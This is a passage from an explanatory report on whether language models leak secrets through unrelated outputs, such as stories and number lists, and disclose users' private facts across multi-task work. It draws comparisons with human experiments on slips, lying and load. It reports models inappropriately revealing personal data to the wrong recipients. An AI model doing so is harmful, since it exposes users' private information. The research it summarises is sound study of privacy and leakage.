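| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
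| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

Some of the traces were obvious. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and its bow and strings. When it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

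The instruction "don't reveal" still made the word harder to guess for four of the five models Holtzman and West also tested without it. When they gave these models a word without asking them to hide it, the guesser scored 97% to 100% for every model except Opus. The instruction lowered the score by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser scored 78% with or without the instruction. As with the bans in the previous section, the instruction mostly suppressed the concept without removing it.

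These scores are less precise than they look. Each model wrote only 15 stories per instruction, and the 420 trials behind most of the scores come from pairing those stories in every possible way. The significance tests treat these trials as independent. If a guesser ranked the stories consistently, a model that leaked nothing could easily score 8 points above or below 50% by luck. Luck could therefore explain the "don't reveal" results for Gemini and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other lists of words. It is unlikely to explain scores near 80% or most of the scores in the "actively hide" column.

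### Why a score below 50% is still a leak

If a weather forecaster is wrong nine days out of ten about whether it will rain, anyone who knows this can expect the opposite of each forecast and be right nine days out of ten. A forecaster is useless only if they are right half the time.

If wet and dry days are equally common, and the forecaster is equally reliable on both, the information in one forecast is

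information in bits = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the proportion of correct forecasts. This gives 0 bits at 50%, 1 bit at either 0% or 100%, and the same value for 20% as for 80%. Applied to the stories, Llama's 79.3% under "don't reveal" is worth 0.26 bits per choice, and GPT-5.4's 8.8% under "actively hide" is worth 0.57. By this measure, GPT-5.4 gave away more by hiding the word thoroughly than Llama did by hiding it badly.

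GPT-5.4 scored so low because a story written to avoid violins looks less like a violin story than one written to avoid something else. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway, so a guesser looking for patience would pick the other story.

An observer can reverse the answer only if they know that the model is avoiding the word. Holtzman and West told some guessers to look for conspicuous absences, but this raised the score above 50% only for Opus and Grok. Most of the guessers couldn't use the information in the stories.

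A score near 50% doesn't prove that a model writes neutrally either, because writing towards some secrets and away from others can average out to the same score. In GPT-5.4's "don't reveal" stories, the guesser was right every time about "entropy" and wrong every time about "bracket". But there was only one story per word, so these extremes could also be due to luck.

Hiding a word does protect it from someone with no idea what it might be. Holtzman and West also gave guessers a single story and up to 20 attempts to name the word. The guessers succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under "don't reveal" and 2 of 210 under "actively hide". The finance assistant's colleague may be more like a guesser in the forced-choice test, since someone who already suspects layoffs only has to check whether the assistant's replies fit that suspicion.

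Several stories read together can reveal more than any one of them alone. In the "actively hide" condition, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for each of the secret words "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. That setting stands out only to someone who has read the other stories.

### Room for the secret to act

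A model makes many choices when it writes a story, and the secret can influence any of them. If the model is about equally likely to write about an office or an orchestra, having "violin" in the prompt may determine which one it writes about. Holtzman and West add that current models are poor at producing varied, random text, so they can't hide the secret's influence among random choices.

Short jokes leave much less room for the secret to show, and the guesser scored between 46% and 55% on them. Several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus wrote the one about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four.

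Even that may leave a different trace. When Opus had no secret, it told the library joke all 15 times, so the joke about atoms could suggest that Opus is hiding something. But the prompt without a secret also described Opus as a creative writer, which may have changed its choice of joke.

The length of a text matters less than how freely the model can choose what to write. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's showed a clear trace of the secret, at 71%. Jokes with a long set-up scored 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. The finance assistant's quarterly report, with its fixed headings and figures, may therefore be safer than its suggestions for the summer trip.

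Larger models left clearer traces of the secret in both families that Holtzman and West tested. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% with 12 billion and 27 billion. Larger models may attend to the secret more reliably, or write more varied stories for it to influence. But if the small models read their own stories, as the main models did, they may just have been poor readers. The reader does affect the score, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time and DeepSeek itself did so 78% of the time.

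Holtzman and West also gave the writer a decoy by telling it to focus on another word instead and not to mention that word either. With a decoy, the guesser's score for Llama's real secret fell to 51%, while its score for the decoy was 71%. The score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for Opus and DeepSeek, but the decoy hardly helped Sonnet.

They take this as evidence that the model writes towards whichever concept it is attending to. In 75 further trials, the guesser guessed the real secret in 12, the decoy in 9, and both in none. The lack of overlap is weak support, because even if the two were independent, both would appear in only one or two trials.

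A decoy can also mislead people outside the laboratory. If the finance assistant concentrates on an office move to avoid hinting at layoffs, staff may conclude that the office is moving.

### Avoiding a number

Avoidance is easier to measure with numbers, because the alternatives are known. Suppose a model has to protect the digit 7, and a user asks for a long string of random digits. An observer who knows only that the secret is a single digit starts with ten possibilities, or log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the model never writes its secret and uses the other nine digits freely, each new digit eliminates one possibility:

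uncertainty left = log₂(10 − number of different digits seen)

After the model has written five different digits, the observer has 2.32 bits of uncertainty left. After nine, the uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0, and the observer knows the secret is 7 although the model never wrote it. If the model picks evenly among the nine digits, this takes about 25 digits on average.

An observer who isn't sure that the model avoids its secret needs a longer string. A random string of 25 digits leaves out a given digit about 7% of the time, but one of 100 digits does so only about 3 times in 100,000. To give nothing away, the model would have to write 7 as often as every other digit. Writing 7 wouldn't disclose the secret, because nothing would distinguish it from the other digits.

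Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that several models do avoid the number they are protecting. They told eight models to keep a number private and then made ordinary requests, such as one for a list of random numbers. All eight refused to give the number when asked directly. To measure avoidance in the lists, they defined

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret ÷ rate expected by chance)

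A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret number, and a score of 0 means it writes the number as often as expected by chance. With two-digit secrets, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69.

Models that suppressed the number more also tended to make it easier to infer. The rank correlation was 0.95, but it came mostly from the gap between models that leaked a lot and models that leaked almost nothing. GPT-5.4 suppressed its number slightly more than Opus did but leaked less, so suppression can't be the only cause of leakage.

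Better evidence comes from prompts that also contained unprotected numbers of the same length. A classifier trained on Opus's answers identified the protected two-digit number 38% of the time, and one trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's identified it 54% of the time. Both identified the unprotected numbers about 1% of the time, which is chance. Having a number in the context window was not enough to leave a detectable trace, so the order to protect the number helped create the leak. This differs from semantic leakage, where a mention of liking yellow was enough. It also differs from an ironic effect, which would make the model write the protected number more often, because the model writes it less often.

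The wording of the secrecy instruction mattered a great deal for Opus. When a long formal policy banned any output, paraphrase or encoding of the number, the classifier got 64% of the digits right. When the instruction was "The secret is", the number, and "Keep it private", the classifier got 5% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

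Fairoze and colleagues trained the classifier on answers under a third, moderately firm instruction, so it may have missed different traces under the short one. But the classifier did better under the emphatic policy than under the instruction it was trained on (64% against 43%), and a mismatch between training and test instructions wouldn't cause that. Each comparison used only ten secret numbers and a single run, so the exact percentages could easily change.

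Surrounding the number with other material sometimes removed the trace. When the number was one line in a file of personal notes, within a biography full of other numbers, the classifier's success rate fell from 38% to 3% for Opus but stayed at about 60% for Gemini. Some busy assistants might therefore leave fainter traces because they have more to read, although reading a biography isn't the same as doing demanding work.

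Most of this leakage came from requests for lists and tables of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues found none when they asked for recipes, quizzes or short paragraphs. But in a separate test with one-digit secrets and real users' prompts, classifiers did better than chance for all six models tested, even after the researchers deleted every digit from the answers, so avoiding the number can't be the whole explanation there.

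A developer could train a model to use every two-digit number equally often. Neutral writing about a company's plans is much harder to define, because nobody can list everything the company might have been planning instead.

### Saying enough but not too much

In a real conversation, someone with a secret often has to show some people that they know it without revealing it to others. The board game The Chameleon requires players to do the same. Everyone sees the same list of 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who the chameleon is. If they vote correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word.

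Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play 100 four-player games in each of several line-ups. When GPT-5 played every part, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the chameleon guessed the word every time it was caught. They would have won about 23% of games (1/4 × 15/16) if they had given uninformative clues and always accused the first player.

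When GPT-4.1 played every role, the chameleon could guess the word about 85% of the time from the first informed player's clue alone. Later clues gave away less. Telling the players to be cryptic made almost no difference for Qwen3 32B. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced how often a caught chameleon guessed the word from 86% to 68%, but the players also caught the chameleon half as often.

These clues differ from the traces in Holtzman and West's stories, because the players were supposed to convey something about the word. The models misjudged how much a listener could work out. Karabag and colleagues found that by default they aimed for moderate openness, which was far too open for a listener that good. The speakers who called a triangle "small" may have made the same mistake. The study didn't have people play under the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether they would hide the word better.

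### Can people do it?

People also find it hard to respond as though they didn't know something. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) played yes-or-no questions to 64 students, some as easy as whether a triangle has three sides, and told them to answer at random. Random answers would be right half the time. The students got 82% of the easy questions right but only 54% of the hard ones, so their knowledge was still affecting their answers.

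Some students may have misunderstood the task. The correct answers came in no obvious order, so a student could answer correctly and still produce a sequence that looked random. But another group got 64% of the easy questions right even after a five-minute discussion of what random answering meant.

In a second experiment, students got 65% of the easy questions right. A chance to win $50 for the most random answers made no significant difference, except that students offered the prize underestimated how many they had got right. Having to answer within two seconds didn't make their answers less random either, so on this task, at least, time pressure didn't increase the influence of what people knew.

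Sparrow and Wegner (2006) found in *Unpriming* that answering a question truthfully first did help students answer it at random. Their random answers were then right 47% to 49% of the time, compared with 58% to 69% without the truthful answer. It also worked when they gave the truthful answer privately, by pressing under the table. Seeing the correct answer on a screen did not help, and seeing the wrong one made their random answers right more often.

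The closest equivalent for a model would be to write the secret in its hidden reasoning before it starts the story. But this would put another copy of the secret in the context window, which might strengthen the secret's influence on the story.

The students' answers leaned towards what they knew, as did the stories under "don't reveal", whereas the models in Fairoze and colleagues' tests avoided what they knew. The instructions may explain this difference, since nobody told the students to keep the answers secret. If someone had, a student who answered every easy question wrongly would have given away as much as one who answered them all correctly.

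A person can get around the problem by tossing a coin, and a model can do the same by running a program that picks random numbers. This works for a list of digits. For a story, a program could pick the setting, but the model would still have to write the rest.

### More realistic secrets

The secrets in Holtzman and West's tests were single words, and only models tried to match them to stories, so it isn't clear how often a human reader would notice the traces. A colleague also sees far more than one story and knows things about the company that none of the guessers in these tests knew.

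One test by Fairoze and colleagues comes closer to an assistant's real work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages for a fictional user, with only some of the user's personal details in its context window. A classifier trained on the model's writing then judged which details had been in the context. Its rate of correct detections was 32 percentage points higher than its rate of false alarms. Another model, which checked for details repeated in the messages, had a gap of 6 points. The test covered only one user's profile, and it measured whether a detail had influenced the text, not whether a reader could identify the detail.

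Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues report in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) that secrets also shift the word probabilities of three small open models during unrelated tasks. The effect persisted when the prompt included a warning that someone would check for leaks.

Newer versions have replaced several models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but further training doesn't necessarily make a model better at hiding a secret. Fairoze and colleagues compared successive training stages of an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, using two-digit secrets. After the first stage, the classifier had 2.91 bits of uncertainty left about the secret, out of a possible 6.64. After the last stage, which trained the model on problems with checkable answers, it had 1.37 bits left.

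## Do people let more slip when they are mentally busy?

People probably do let more slip when they are mentally busy, but there is little direct evidence. In several experiments, people with something else on their minds restrained themselves less or took less account of what their listener knew. Hardly any of these people had a secret to keep, though, and the experiments on lying give conflicting results.

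### Holding back a reaction

Von Hippel and Gonsalkorale (2005) ran the experiment closest to blurting something out. In *That Is Bloody Revolting!*, they offered a chicken foot to people who had never eaten one. Half had to remember an eight-digit number at the time, and some were under strong social pressure to pretend the food looked appealing. Those under pressure who had no number to remember were the least likely to react negatively. The pressure therefore seems to have helped people hold back a negative reaction mainly when they had attention to spare.

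Everyone had already taken a Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "green" printed in red and have to suppress the urge to read it and instead name the colour of the ink. Those who did better on the test also hid their disgust better, so the number probably interfered with inhibition and didn't just put people in a worse mood.

Disgust arises on the spot and brings an urge to show it, whereas the finance employee has known about the layoffs for weeks and feels no such urge to announce them. The nearest equivalent would be wincing when the colleague mentions a summer trip. A busy employee may be less able to prevent that trace of the secret.

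### Losing track of what the listener knows

An employee can also give something away by briefly forgetting that the colleague doesn't know it. The main evidence comes from Horton and Keysar's *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996), which used a shape-describing game like the one in the pink elephants experiment, except that nobody had to conceal anything. A speaker might describe a triangle with a smaller one nearby, and the listener could see the smaller triangle in some cases but not in others.

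According to *Audience design*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page on this research, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only if the listener could see both triangles. Under time pressure, their choice of words no longer depended on what the listener could see. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to say from their own point of view, then check the plan for anything the listener doesn't share. A rushed speaker may start talking before finishing that check, and a bottleneck could lead to leaks in the same way.

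Two things weaken the link with secrets. Rushed speakers could stop distinguishing between the hidden and visible triangles either by mentioning the hidden one more often or by mentioning the visible one less often, and only the first would be a leak. The hidden triangle also wasn't a secret, so speakers had little reason to check carefully that they didn't mention it.

Other kinds of load seem to have similar effects. Loy (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, cites evidence that speakers take less account of their listeners when they have more to remember. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* (2024) describes the same pattern in children aged eight and ten. According to Damen and colleagues, work by Wardlow Lane and Ferreira shows that speakers are especially likely to leak hidden information when they have too few mental resources left to correct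 themselves.

Differences between people also support this. In *Individual differences in switching and inhibition predict perspective-taking across the lifespan*, Long, Horton and colleagues (2018) tested speakers aged 17 to 84 and found that how well they allowed for the listener depended partly on their ability to inhibit responses and switch attention. *Perspective-taking in comprehension, production, and memory* found that working memory predicted how well people did this when speaking. But the same people's scores had little in common across speaking, listening and writing reminders for their future selves. If allowing for someone else's knowledge isn't a single ability, results from describing triangles may not carry over to guarding a secret.

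Researchers also disagree about how self-centred people are in these games. In some experiments that Damen and colleagues review, speakers and listeners took shared knowledge into account almost from the start. Some critics argue that the games cause many of the errors because they require an unusual amount of selective attention.

Load may also matter more when people are trying hard, because it can take away what they gain from the effort. Cane and colleagues (2016) gave listeners something to remember while they worked out which object a speaker meant. In the first experiment, a heavier load made no difference to how listeners used the speaker's perspective. In the second, which rewarded speed and accuracy, listeners with a light load used the speaker's perspective from the earliest moments, but those with a heavy load did not.

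Loy adds that speakers will make the effort to consider their listener if they have enough reason to. This seems to conflict with Wardlow Lane and Liersch's finding that paying speakers to keep an object confidential made them reveal it more. Perhaps motivation helps when it directs attention to the listener but hurts when it directs attention to the secret.

### Filling in a form

Studies of personal data have much larger samples. Veltri and Ivchenko, in *The impact of different forms of cognitive scarcity on online privacy disclosure*, asked 969 British adults 30 questions about themselves, most of them sensitive, and let them answer "I prefer not to say". One group first had to learn the surnames that went with 16 children's first names. Another did 80 rounds of a Stroop test meant to cause ego depletion, a contested effect in which self-control runs down with use. A control group answered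 questions about shopping instead.

Both tasks increased disclosure, which was scored from 0 for someone who refused every sensitive question to 1 for someone who answered them all. The estimated coefficient was 0.20 for the memory task (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31) and 0.17 for the Stroop task (0.04 to 0.29).

These look like large effects, but they can't be the average differences between the groups. The average score across all participants was 0.95. If the three groups were the same size and the tasks had really added 0.20 and 0.17, then

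control group's average = 0.95 − (0.20 + 0.17) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83

The memory group would then have averaged 1.03, which would mean answering more questions than there were. This happens because the effect of each task also varied with people's emotions in the model, so the coefficients describe someone who scores zero on every emotion scale included, not a typical participant. The average effect must have been much smaller, since people answered about 22 of the 23 sensitive questions that counted towards the score.

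The memory task also seems to have ended before the form began, so the experiment may have measured the after-effects of load. It counted any answer as disclosure, true or not.

Even a large effect would be weak evidence about guarded secrets. Slepian (2024) distinguishes keeping a secret from a general preference for privacy. Many people would rather not discuss their sex life at work, for example, but don't keep it secret that they have one. Someone who answers a question on a form has usually decided that it is all right to answer. Load might make that decision more careless, which matters when a stranger asks for information. But the employee decided weeks ago not to tell colleagues about the layoffs, and a slip would be a failure to carry out that decision.

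### Honest reports of dice

Experiments on lying come closer, because a liar knows something that the listener doesn't. In *Limited capacity to lie*, Van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) had 173 people roll a die three times under a cup, where nobody else could see it. Just before they reported the results, a computer told them they would receive the number on their first roll in euros. Throughout, they had to remember either two letters or eight.

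If everyone had been honest, the first roll would have averaged about 3.5. People with two letters reported an average of 4.24, and 27% of them claimed a six, compared with about 17% expected by chance. People with eight letters reported an average of 3.60, and only 10% claimed a six. The difference between the averages is about 0.42 standard deviations (p = 0.009). The two groups' reports didn't differ on the other two rolls, which paid nothing.

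Van ’t Veer and colleagues conclude that lying takes mental capacity, partly because people need to justify it to themselves. But the researchers told participants that payment depended on remembering the letters. Only 59% of those with eight letters recalled them all in the right order, so many may have doubted they would be paid at all. A lie would then have been worth less to them than to people with two letters, which could explain some of the difference.

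Time pressure had the opposite effect in a 2012 experiment by Shalvi and colleagues, which van ’t Veer and colleagues discuss. People lied more about their dice rolls when they had to hurry. Foerster and colleagues objected that those participants could have decided what to report while still reading the instructions. In their own experiment, people who reported a roll immediately were more honest than those who reported it after a short delay. The difference disappeared when people did the task a second time, so practice may matter as much as speed.

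Even if mental load makes people more honest, that wouldn't show that they let more slip. Someone who privately rolls a two and reports a two may never have intended to hide it. The report is a slip only if the person had decided to say "six" and then said "two" by mistake. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the reports, because only the participant knows the roll and the plan.

### Slower lies

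Lying usually takes longer than telling the truth. Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, cite a meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues that put the difference at 1.05 standard deviations, even after correcting for publication bias. In a concealed information test, people answer yes or no to a series of items, and they respond more slowly when they are hiding that they recognise one.

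Some researchers want to use mental load to catch liars. They reason that lying is already hard work, so anything that makes an interview harder should affect liars more than honest people. An interviewer might ask for a story in reverse order, insist on eye contact or give the suspect a second task. According to Brennan and Hutchison, such methods bring out more signs of lying in structured interviews. But a 2018 meta-analysis by Verschuere and colleagues found that the difference in response time between lies and truths was smaller under high load than under low load. That would happen if load slowed honest answers more than lies.

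Brennan and Hutchison tested this with short questions such as "What is your dream car?". Students first answered truthfully on paper. Later they answered aloud after seeing the cue "Truth" or "Lie", while remembering either four dots in a straight line or six scattered ones. The table shows how long they took to start speaking, in milliseconds.

| | High load | Low load |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (75 people): lies | 1,294 | 1,266 |
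| Experiment 1: truths | 941 | 1,085 |
| Experiment 1: difference | 353 | 181 |
| Experiment 2 (155 people): lies | 2,104 | 2,089 |
| Experiment 2: truths | 1,668 | 1,634 |
| Experiment 2: difference | 436 | 455 |

In the first experiment, the difference in response time between lies and honest answers nearly doubled under high load, as people who use load to detect lies would hope. But high load slowed lies by only 28 milliseconds. Most of the change came from honest answers, which were 144 milliseconds faster, and it is hard to see why remembering more dots would speed those up. In the second experiment, which had twice as many people and used a computer to present the questions, load made almost no difference.

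The six dots were harder to remember. In the second experiment, students put 78% of them in the right place, compared with 95% of the four dots. But the students may have stopped thinking about the dots while they answered questions. An earlier study by Rowthorn, which used digits, also found no extra slowing of lies and raised the same doubt.

The mental tasks that did slow lies more than truths were mostly ones people performed while answering, such as a memory task built into the questions. Debey and colleagues found the effect when they interfered with people continuously as they answered, but not when they depleted people's self-control beforehand. Pashler's evidence on remembered digits supports this pattern, so tasks using dots and digits may understate how much writing a report interferes with keeping a secret.

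People can keep a secret even when lying is harder. An employee who takes an extra half-second to say "I haven't heard anything about April" has still kept the layoffs secret. The employee may not even need to lie, since they could say "ask facilities about the desks" without revealing the layoffs or saying anything false.

The delay could still be a sign of lying. Three research assistants watched Brennan and Hutchison's recordings and judged whether each answer was true. People who were slower to lie were easier to catch, but people who were slower to tell the truth were more often mistaken for liars. Response times accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in how accurately people were judged.

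Listeners also interpret a pause according to what follows it. In a 1978 experiment by Kraut, a seven-second pause made someone who denied using marijuana sound dishonest, but made someone who admitted it sound truthful. A colleague who hears a long pause before "I haven't heard anything" may therefore become suspicious, but the same pause before bad news would seem natural.

### How close the experiments come

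A direct test would give people something to conceal, make some of them mentally busier than others, and count how often they revealed it. Most of these experiments leave out at least one of those steps.

| Experiment | What people had to hide | Load | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel and Gonsalkorale | Disgust at a chicken foot | Eight digits | Negative reactions |
| Horton and Keysar | Nothing | Time pressure | Unnecessary adjectives |
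| Wardlow Lane and Liersch | The identity of a shape | None | Revealing descriptions |
| Veltri and Ivchenko | Nothing in particular | A memory task, apparently beforehand | Questions answered |
| Van ’t Veer and colleagues | A low roll, if they chose to lie | Eight letters | Average reported rolls |
| Brennan and Hutchison | The true answer | Six dots | Response times |

Only the chicken foot experiment has all three, and its participants were hiding a reaction rather than information. The evidence that load makes people reveal secrets is therefore indirect. Load weakens restraint, makes people think more about what they are trying to suppress, and can make them lose track of what a listener knows. Each of these effects should make slips more likely, but by an unknown amount.

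Brennan and Hutchison came close to measuring whether people let more slip when they are mentally busy. A student who sees the cue "Lie" and then gives the true answer has disclosed what the instructions said to withhold. In the second experiment, Brennan and Hutchison discarded 17.9% of trials, or nearly 900, because students hadn't followed the instructions. The discarded trials apparently included late answers and other mistakes as well as accidental truths, and the paper doesn't compare them between high and low load. Students with better control of their attention did make fewer errors when they had to lie. If that control keeps the truth from coming out, a load that occupies it should produce more errors. The data are public, so a researcher could check whether students blurted out the truth more often while remembering six dots.

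## Do models disclose more when they have more to do?

Models disclose more private information over a long run of work than in a single message, but there is little evidence that the workload itself is the cause. A longer run gives them more chances to disclose something. Disclosure also depends heavily on whether the task calls for the private information. Hardly any experiments have made a model's work harder while keeping the number of chances and the task's need for the information the same.

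### Who may know what

Most of these tests rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that define a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. Changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, the finance assistant may send the layoff figure to the board but not to the colleague who asks about desks. Similarly, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support.

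A model can break these norms without failing to keep a secret, because in many of the tests nobody tells it what is private and it has to work that out for itself. A model that mentions a user's divorce to a landlord may have misjudged what landlords need to know, whereas one that mentions the layoffs after being told not to has failed to follow an instruction.

Researchers usually have a second model read the output and mark which private items it states. Fu and colleagues use these marks to calculate a leakage rate, which is the share of private items disclosed, and a violation rate, which is the share of cases with at least one disclosure. They also measure how much of the necessary information the output includes, because a model that wrote nothing would have perfect privacy scores.

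*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of this kind. It has four tiers. The first concerns only types of information, and the second adds who would receive it and why. The third requires reasoning about what other people know, and in the fourth the model summarises a meeting and lists what people need to do next. GPT-4's judgements of what was private correlated with people's at 0.8 in the first tier and 0.1 in the third. The later tiers are more complicated, but they also pose different problems, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 was overloaded.

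### How often current models disclose

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on routine requests, such as arranging a hotel room or a company dinner. Each model's memory held 30 statements about an invented user, three of which pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes or financial distress. The model could complete the task without mentioning this fact. The table shows how often at least one of five replies to the same request named the fact.

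| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% |

Three of the five models almost never disclosed the fact when given the privacy prompt, although their replies often contained traces of it, such as a request for a fridge to keep medication in. The prompt had little effect on how well the models did the tasks. But each task was a single short reply, so the results show how models behave when they have little to do. An experimenter would need a great many trials to tell whether heavier work raises rates this low.

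### More work means more chances

Like each sentence of a long report, each extra task is another chance to disclose a secret. Suppose the finance assistant has a 2% chance of disclosing the layoffs in each task it does. The chance that it discloses them at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of disclosing a secret on each task, the chance that it does so at least once over 20 tasks is about 33%. This increase comes from having more chances to disclose. An effect of load would raise the rate per task. If heavier work raised it to 3%, for example, the chance over 20 tasks would be 46%. An experimenter can separate the two effects by comparing the rate per task under light and heavy workloads.

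In the best-known result on accumulated work, models disclosed more because they had more chances to. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten users with about 147 personal facts each and had models write messages for them, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. After one task, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the facts to someone who shouldn't have received them. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% after five runs of every task.

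But each task was a separate prompt with the same memories, so GPT-5 had no more to do in the fortieth task than in the first. An average risk of about 0.25% per fact in each task would be enough to produce the 9.6%. (The first task had a lower rate, but some tasks lead to more disclosure than others.) At that risk, GPT-5 would disclose about 40% of the facts over five runs if it were equally likely to disclose each one. The lower figure of 25.1% suggests that it disclosed some facts repeatedly and others hardly ever.

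Models that disclosed less also tended to be less useful. GPT-4o inappropriately disclosed 14.8% of the facts over the five runs but included only 44% of what its messages needed, while Qwen-3 32B disclosed 69.1% and included 58%. The data also have weaknesses. GPT-5 decided which facts were private. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many of the memories make sense only alongside others and that a large part of the published data has no labels.

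*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used the same invented users in conversations between two agents. It concludes that leakage compounds as conversations get longer. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of private facts disclosed rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to about 4.9% in six-turn ones. A constant risk of 1.6% per turn would have produced 9.2% over six turns, so the extra turns alone could more than account for the increase. The rate barely changed for Qwen3-8B-Thinking and stayed below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

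Almost every model disclosed the most in the first or second turn and less in each turn after that. If the growing conversation had overloaded the models, disclosure per turn should have risen. However, the models may have shared, in the early turns, most of the facts that seemed relevant, which would hide a modest effect of load.

Comparisons between live and static tests have the same problem. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher privacy risks when agents act in a changing environment than in fixed test cases. An agent in a changing environment has more to keep track of, but it usually also takes more steps, and it can disclose something at any step.

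### More to read

Fu and colleagues came closer to varying the size of a single job. Their agents searched simulated emails, chats and calendars, then sent a message to someone inside or outside the company. In one case, a data scientist asks a department head for a bigger computing budget, and the agent also learns that the data scientist played video games while waiting for failed jobs. When each case had four necessary and four private items, nine models had violation rates from 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3). DeepSeek-R1 also shared only 53% of the necessary items.

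They then gave GPT-5 between one and 12 items of each kind. The violation rate rose with the number of items, but the leakage rate fell. We would expect the violation rate to rise because there were more private items to leak. With a fixed 2% risk each, 12 items would give a violation rate of about 22%. GPT-5 also left out more of the necessary items, which suggests that the bigger job was harder. The fall in leakage despite this is weak evidence against load as a cause, because private items may have dropped out along with necessary ones if the message didn't grow in proportion to the material.

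Making each item longer, by contrast, increased both leakage and violations, and GPT-5 also passed on more of the necessary information. Longer documents give a model more to read, but they also contain more detail and more links between the private matter and the task. Fu and colleagues didn't compare them with documents padded to the same length with irrelevant text, so the cause could be the added content rather than the amount of reading.

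*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tested models on texts from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens long and reports that privacy gets worse with length. Over that range, GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 63% to 54% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 60% to 30%. But the score came from multiple-choice questions, such as how many phone numbers the text contained. Models are poor at counting, and a model that gives the wrong count hasn't disclosed any of the numbers.

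Models can still refuse to disclose a secret when the context is long. Fairoze and colleagues put a social security number in a personal agent's context window, alongside up to 256,000 tokens of text. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the number in response to a direct request. But a direct request is the easiest kind to recognise, so this result doesn't rule out accidental disclosure during other tasks.

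*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) added unrelated work between the secret and the request for it. In each of 1,000 conversations, the user's first turn gave a phone number, an email address, a social security number or a credit card number. Up to six turns of unrelated tasks followed, such as professional writing and structured reasoning. A final message then asked for the secret plainly, with a justification, or by applying pressure.

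DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the secret in response to at least one of the three requests in 39% of conversations, GPT-OSS-120B in 48% and Qwen3-VL-235B in 55%. The number of intervening turns made little difference. Its association with disclosure was between 0.07 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the type of secret. The models gave email addresses in 57% to 81% of replies but social security numbers in at most 6%.

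The intervening turns were already written, so the models read about other work without doing any of it, which makes this a poor test of load. The conversations were also short, averaging about 480 tokens. Maldonado Romero doesn't describe any instruction to keep the information secret, and an assistant that repeats a user's own email address on request may just be doing its job.

No published experiment seems to have given a model a secret and made its other work harder without changing the length of the text or the number of chances to disclose the secret. Mittal's small test had some of these features, but it used bans on particular words, which weren't secrets. Adding an arithmetic problem didn't weaken those bans.

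### When the task calls for the secret

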